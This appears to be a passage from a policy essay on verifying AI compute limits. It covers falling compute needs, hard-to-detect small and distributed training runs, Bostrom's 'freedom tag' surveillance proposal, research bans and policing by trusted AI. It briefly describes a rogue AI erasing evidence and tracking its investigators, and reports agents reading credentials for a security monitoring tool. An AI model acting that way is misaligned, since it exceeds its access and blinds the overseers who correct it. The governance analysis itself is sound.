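IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic once called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation but has recommended 10²⁵ since June. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the higher figure alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that, since the disclosure said "most", the strongest Claude models could have used more. He suggested that if one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer using the newest methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. This is a fair correction, but at sixfold a year a threefold difference disappears in about seven months.

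### From 100,000 chips to 100

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. Each tenfold drop in that requirement would take about 1.3 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 6) if it falls sixfold a year, or about 2.1 years if it falls threefold a year. The table also shows the share of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips that an enforcer would have to absorb at each stage, counting each chip as one H100.

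| H100-equivalents needed | Time at sixfold a year | Time at threefold a year | Share to absorb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Now | Now | More than 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | More than 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | More than 99.995% |
| 100 | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | More than 99.9995% |

At the lower levels, an enforcer would also have to absorb computers that nobody bought for AI. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has roughly a sixth of an H100's peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. About 600 of them would match 100 H100s on paper, and a few large internet cafés could own that many. Gamers own millions of comparable cards, so an enforcer could not absorb enough of them without searching homes.

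Monitoring becomes harder too. Satellites cannot reliably detect data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, which inspectors could plausibly visit. At 0.1 MW, enough for 100 H100-equivalents, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity. Inspectors could not tell from the outside which of these buildings to enter, since 43 percent of American commercial buildings have the same kind of air conditioning as a data centre of this size.

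The breakout time B shrinks as well. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s needs 289 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If better algorithms achieve the same result with a sixth of the computation, the site needs only 48 days. An agency that takes 60 days to detect and respond would then be too slow.

A violator might not need to keep all its chips at one site. In ordinary training, chips exchange results constantly over very fast cables. In low-bandwidth training, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes, so an internet connection can be enough. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, far below the limits in most proposals, and it used data-centre chips. Gaming cards have less memory and home connections are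 slower, so a secret project on thousands of home computers would be much harder to run. But no building would look unusual, so inspectors would have to find the project through its network traffic or its members.

### Whether the leaders stay ahead

One reply is that a small project will always be behind, because better algorithms help everyone but leading developers also keep buying hardware. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a leader's compute grows fourfold a year while a hidden project's stays fixed, the leader's hardware advantage grows 16-fold in two years. By the time a few hundred chips can produce one of today's most capable models, defenders should have much better models.

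This reply is fairly strong for hacking, where defenders with better AI can fix flaws before a weaker system finds them, as Christiano's "free energy" argument suggests. It is weaker where attacking is much easier than defending. An AI that helped someone release a lethal virus would be dangerous even if hospitals had a far more capable one. The reply is also weaker under a treaty that stops the leading developers, because their lead would shrink as hidden projects benefited from any research that continued.

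### Bostrom's argument for preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what a society could do if mass destruction became easy. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could have banned glass and confiscated windows, but absorbing would have failed because the ingredients were too common, and fragments of glass would have remained everywhere. Bostrom thinks humanity was simply lucky that the materials for real nuclear bombs are hard to make.

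He hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies greatly improve their policing and international cooperation. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or at least a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

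Punishment would not solve the problem, because some people would destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. He suggests that dissuading half of them might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because a handful of people can devastate the world if the technology is destructive enough. States would therefore need to intercept every attempt during its preparation.

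Bostrom has many technologies in mind, not only AI. For AI, the group to watch could be much larger than his one in a million, because someone who trains a dangerous system may want only money or prestige and expect to keep the system under control.

### The freedom tag

As an example of such policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to AI software that interprets them in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the recording and can question the wearer, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

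Bostrom thinks falling technology prices might bring the cost of the system down to about $140 per person per year. He calculates that covering the world would then cost less than 1 percent of global economic output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He adds that the system would plausibly pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

Staffing would depend on how often the software was wrong. If it wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, the world would need about 740,000 full-time officers. With one false alarm per person per day, it would need about 270 million.

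The tag's camera could expose a person training a forbidden model by filming the screen, so the authorities would not have to break any encryption. But if a rogue AI rented servers by itself, there would be no tagged person to film, so the authorities would have to monitor computers as well as people.

### Mistakes and misuse

Even very accurate software would accuse many innocent people, because plotters are rare. Suppose 8,000 of 8 billion people are plotters, and the software catches 99 percent of the plotters but wrongly accuses one innocent person in 10,000. It would identify about 7,900 plotters and 800,000 innocent people, or roughly a hundred for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning people even at that ratio. He also mentions milder measures, such as keeping suspects away from dangerous equipment or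 requiring only people on a watch list to wear the tag.

Deliberate misuse could do more harm than mistakes. Bostrom warns that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives. People who thought everything they said was being recorded might stop saying anything controversial. Surveillance might also radicalise some of the people being watched, creating more of the people it was meant to stop.

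These dangers would begin before anyone switched the system on. A new technology might come with only days of warning, while a surveillance system would take years to build, so Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving most of it unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if its builders never intend to switch it on. He replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but later governments would inherit the system and could change its rules.

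Every country would also have to take part. Bostrom compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other states would have grounds to complain, and strong global governance would be needed to compel the holdout to join. He warns that a world government created for this purpose could fall into the wrong hands, and that people might then have no better-run country left to learn from.

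Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The paper gives one reason in favour and leaves the overall judgement open. It says very little about the disadvantages, on the grounds that they are already well known.

He suggests limiting abuse through what he calls structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a given decision, with names and faces removed where possible. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens would watch an anonymized recording, and the authorities would receive the full version only if at least ten voted to release it.

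Such rules could stop a curious officer from spying on a neighbour. They would do less against a government that redefined what counted as suspicious, because people still decide the rules that encryption enforces about who sees what. The software would then search for protesters as efficiently as for bomb-makers unless the independent parties refused to cooperate, and a government determined to stay in power would try to appoint those parties.

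A rogue AI could also use a worldwide surveillance system to learn who was investigating it and to erase evidence of its activity. OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool in July 2026, so it would be unwise to assume that a much larger monitoring system would be safe.

### Restricting the research

An enforcer could instead try to stop the compute requirement from falling. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. If such restrictions slowed the fall from sixfold to twofold a year, the requirement would take 6.6 years instead of 2.6 to drop from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to future work to estimate how much a research ban would slow the fall.

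The restrictions would work only if someone could define the forbidden research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempt a definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, but for the milder purpose of limiting how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and would rather include harmless work than miss dangerous work. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This is reasonable when the aim is to slow a large company, but a small experiment could still reveal a much more efficient algorithm.

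The enforcer would also have to detect research. The draft treaty includes monitoring where researchers work, much as the American consultants of 1946 expected inspectors to track scientists. That might be feasible for the few thousand people at leading companies. But it would not cover AI systems that do research, and McCandlish expects these to do more work on algorithms. Inspectors would therefore have to check that AI systems running on permitted chips were not improving the methods the treaty was meant to freeze.

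A ban cannot undo what researchers have already published, and new discoveries would be difficult to keep secret. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons, the government closes the physics departments, and the dismissed students try to guess why. Some work it out, and the secret gets out if even one of them publishes it. Bostrom still favours discouraging particularly dangerous research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, because a delay gives people time to prepare defences.

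Limiting the compute available for research may be easier than policing ideas. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies use no more than 15 percent of their compute to make AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They do not think this would be enough on its own, and they would use the year to set up stronger controls.

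Plan A, one of the stronger regimes they mention, takes nearly the opposite approach to research. According to backslashN, it would publish advances in algorithms, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them was monitored. This would make it harder for one company or country to gain a secret lead. But if 1,000 hidden chips became enough for dangerous AI, publication would give the most efficient methods to the people inspectors could not find.

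### Policing by trusted AI

AI systems could also do more of the policing. In Bostrom's scheme, software picks out suspicious behaviour and human officers decide how to respond. A trusted AI could make those decisions too, which would remove the need for hundreds of thousands of officers and reduce the response time R to seconds. It might also protect privacy better than people can. An AI inspector could read a company's secret training code, report only whether the code broke the rules, and delete everything it had seen.

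This approach assumes that developers can build an AI that keeps following its rules when a capable opponent tries to corrupt it, which they cannot yet promise. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to keep humans overseeing AI that improves itself. Restricting research could give developers time to solve this problem, but it might also block some of the necessary work, since researchers learn a lot about controlling capable systems by building them.

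It also assumes that whoever directs the AI police can be trusted. Human officers sometimes refuse orders, but AI police loyal to a ruler would not. Bostrom notes that a centralised AI police force might suppress any resistance, removing one of the restraints that keep a ruler from killing large numbers of people. He adds that a ruler this secure, in an economy made rich by automation, would have less reason to kill them. The ruler could still want to silence or imprison people.

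Finally, the police AI would need access to the computers it watched and the authority to shut them down. If its developers were wrong about its loyalties, they would have given a rogue AI that access without it having to break in.
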